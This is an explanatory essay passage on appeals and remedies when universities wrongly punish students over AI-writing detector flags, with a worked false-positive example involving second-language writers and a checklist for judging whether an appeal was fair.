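A university cannot tell how many students it has wrongly punished just by counting the findings it reverses on appeal. Suppose one university wrongly punishes 20 students in a year, two of them appeal and one wins. Another wrongly punishes two students, both appeal and one wins. Each university reverses one finding, but the first has made ten times as many mistakes.

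In the United States, for example, KFF, a health policy research group, found that when private Medicare plans refused to approve care in advance in 2022, people appealed only about 10% of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly reversed about 83% of those. The other refusals were probably sounder on average, but it is hard to believe that they were all correct.

Some students may not appeal because the penalty is mild, which the OIA suggests as one explanation for the small number of AI complaints it receives. Others lack time, money or confidence. Law students are the most overrepresented group among those who complain to the OIA. Universities seem unlikely to treat them worse than other students, so they may complain more because they are more comfortable with formal procedures.

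A high appeal rate is more informative than a low one. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw that calls for redesigning or dropping the system. To learn about findings that nobody appealed, a university could have someone independent review 60 of them, chosen at random, each year. If all 60 had adequate evidence, the share of unsupported findings among those not appealed would probably be below about 5%.

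### Putting the error right

After annulling a finding, the university should also undo the accusation's other effects. It should mark the work as if nobody had raised a suspicion, preferably using a marker who doesn't know about the case. It should then reconsider any decisions that depended on the mark, such as the degree class, a scholarship or permission to continue. If the student missed a deadline for a placement or a further course because of the case, the university should itself ask the other organisation for an extension.

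Clearing the record means removing the finding from everywhere it could be used, including the list that staff check for a second offence. The university can keep a separate, restricted file for audits. The student should also get a letter confirming that there is no finding, since professional bodies may ask about past investigations as well as penalties.

A correction should go to everyone who was told about the accusation. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In the United States, the federal student records law lets students ask a school to amend inaccurate records, though they can't use it to dispute the academic merit of a grade. Publishing has no such routine. If an agent or a prize committee withdraws a book over a detector's flag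 and later changes its mind, it should write to everyone who received the first message, because an apology sent only to the author won't bring back a foreign publisher that dropped the book.

Compensation is possible but usually modest. In 2025, universities offered £875,933 after OIA recommendations and £962,979 in settlements, for complaints of every kind. EdCentral reports that a university had to apologise and pay £6,000 for the severe distress it caused by mishandling an allegation about an online exam, though that case did not involve AI. Newby won his case but did not get his tuition or costs back.

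An error in a shared tool can affect many students, so correcting one case is not enough. Suppose staff treated 10% as the threshold when the policy said 20%. Cases that began with a score between those figures should never have started, and the university can find them all by searching its records. It should annul the findings that rest on the score, without waiting for students to apply. Parliament similarly quashed the Horizon convictions by statute, so that hundreds of people did not have to appeal one by one.

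Institutions sometimes change their procedures for future cases but leave past decisions in place. The Ontario Ombudsman describes a university that changed its discipline policy after its own ombudsman questioned the fairness of an academic fraud inquiry, but refused to reopen the expelled student's case. The Ontario Ombudsman got the university to agree to write a fairness guide, but the student stayed expelled. Switching off a detector similarly protects future students but does nothing for those the university has already punished.

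### One appeal that reopens other cases

Suppose a university uses a detector with a 90% detection rate and a reported false positive rate of 0.5%, and about 10% of essays are AI-written. A flagged essay then has about a 95% chance of being AI-written. Mei, who writes in a second language, gets a zero for a flagged 350-word reflection. On appeal she names 20 short pieces she wrote under supervision, and the detector flags four. A 0.5% error rate would produce that many flags only about three times in a million, so the reviewer overturns the finding.

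To check whether the fault is specific to Mei's style or common among writers like her, the university runs the same version of the detector on essays from before November 2022. It flags 24 of 400 short pieces by second-language writers (6%) and 4 of 800 other essays (0.5%). At that 6% false positive rate, a flagged short piece by a second-language writer has only about a 63% chance of being written by AI.

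Next, the university looks up how many such pieces it has scanned with this version. If there were 1,000, it should expect 90 correct flags and 54 false ones, instead of the four or five false ones it had assumed. Suppose 60 of these 144 flags led to a finding. In 15 of those cases, other evidence, such as an invented source, is enough without the detector, so those findings can stand. The other 45 depended on the flag.

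Although 63% is still more likely than not, the panels weighed everything else with 95% in mind. Drafts that divide the odds of AI authorship by ten lower 95% to about 67%, so a panel using the "more likely than not" standard would still find against the student. The same drafts lower 63% to about 14%, so the panel should have cleared the student.

The university therefore annuls all 45 findings, writes to each student and restores the marks. It rehears a case only if there is evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. It gives the same review to admissions that students made in return for a lighter penalty, since innocent people accept such deals too. Some students who cheated, perhaps more than half of the 45, will benefit because the university relied on a number that nobody had checked for this group. The university also deletes any note about the 84 students it flagged but did not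 punish, tests the detector versions before and after this one, and tells the vendor and other universities that use it.

### Individual appeals and system audits

Critics object that appeal rights leave the people harmed by errors to correct them. The accused has to spot the error, gather the evidence and meet the deadline, often while studying, and a successful appeal changes one mark but leaves the detector in use. Landau and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest official decisions, and that organisations offering free legal help have very little capacity.

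Outside reviewers can't handle the workload either. The OIA now receives four times as many complaints per student as it did in 2008, and Dickinson (2026), in *The OIA is getting faster*, argues that the scheme was never designed for its current workload.

The objection is right about a university that relies on appeals alone. Kaminski and Urban note that American proposals have concentrated on the alternative, which is to regulate the system in advance through testing and audits. They want an individual right to contest as well, and the example of Mei supports them. The detector could have passed an audit of average error rates, because short essays by second-language writers were a small share of the total. The university learned from her appeal where to look. An audit also can't find a misquoted viva transcript or restore anyone's mark.

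Appeals need audits just as much, because Mei's result alone could not show whether 1% or 50% of similar students had the same problem. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter account of the same workshop, makes the general point that challenging one decision can uncover systemic errors. That happens only if someone is responsible for following up.

Ombudsmen are well placed to spot recurring problems because they see many files. At the University of Victoria in Canada, the ombudsperson found six unfair practices across academic integrity cases, according to The Martlet's *Report suggests students being treated unfairly in academic misconduct cases*. One was "flipping the burden", which meant asking students to prove their innocence. Australia's ombudsman can open an investigation without a complaint. Its head of operations, Sarah Bendall, has told universities to treat complaints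 as "free feedback", according to Times Higher Education's *Treat student complaints as learning opportunities* (2025).

A university can build the link into its rules by requiring whoever upholds an appeal to record the cause, such as a wrong file, an unread draft or a detector error. Any cause that could affect other people would trigger a search for similar cases, and a named official would report the result. Landau and colleagues also want an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system that proves insufficiently contestable. The university should decide in advance what would make it stop, because admitting a mistake becomes much harder after it has paid for a detector and used it to punish students.

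### A checklist for judging an appeal

| Question | Sign of a fair appeal | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided it? | Someone new to the case, with power to reverse the finding | A name from the original decision |
| What could they consider? | Whether the evidence supports the finding | "Grounds not met" and nothing more |
| What did the accused have? | The full file and reasons before the deadline began to run | Evidence that first appears in the refusal |
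| Could the accused add evidence? | Yes, including anything the institution had held back | A bar on tests that the first panel refused |
| Could anyone rerun the detector? | Yes, on the same version | A lost version whose flag still counts |
| Did the reviewer check the records? | They read the drafts and transcripts | They read only the panel's summary |
| Did both sides have deadlines? | Yes, and the institution met its own | Months of silence |
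| Did the penalty wait? | Yes, and the transcript gave nothing away | "Results withheld" |
| Could appealing make things worse? | No | A threat of a heavier penalty |
| Do the reasons answer the accused? | Each main point gets a reply | A standard letter |
| If the appeal succeeded, what changed? | The mark, the records and what third parties know | Only the penalty |
| Did anyone look for similar cases? | The institution recorded the cause and searched | A new policy, with old findings left alone |
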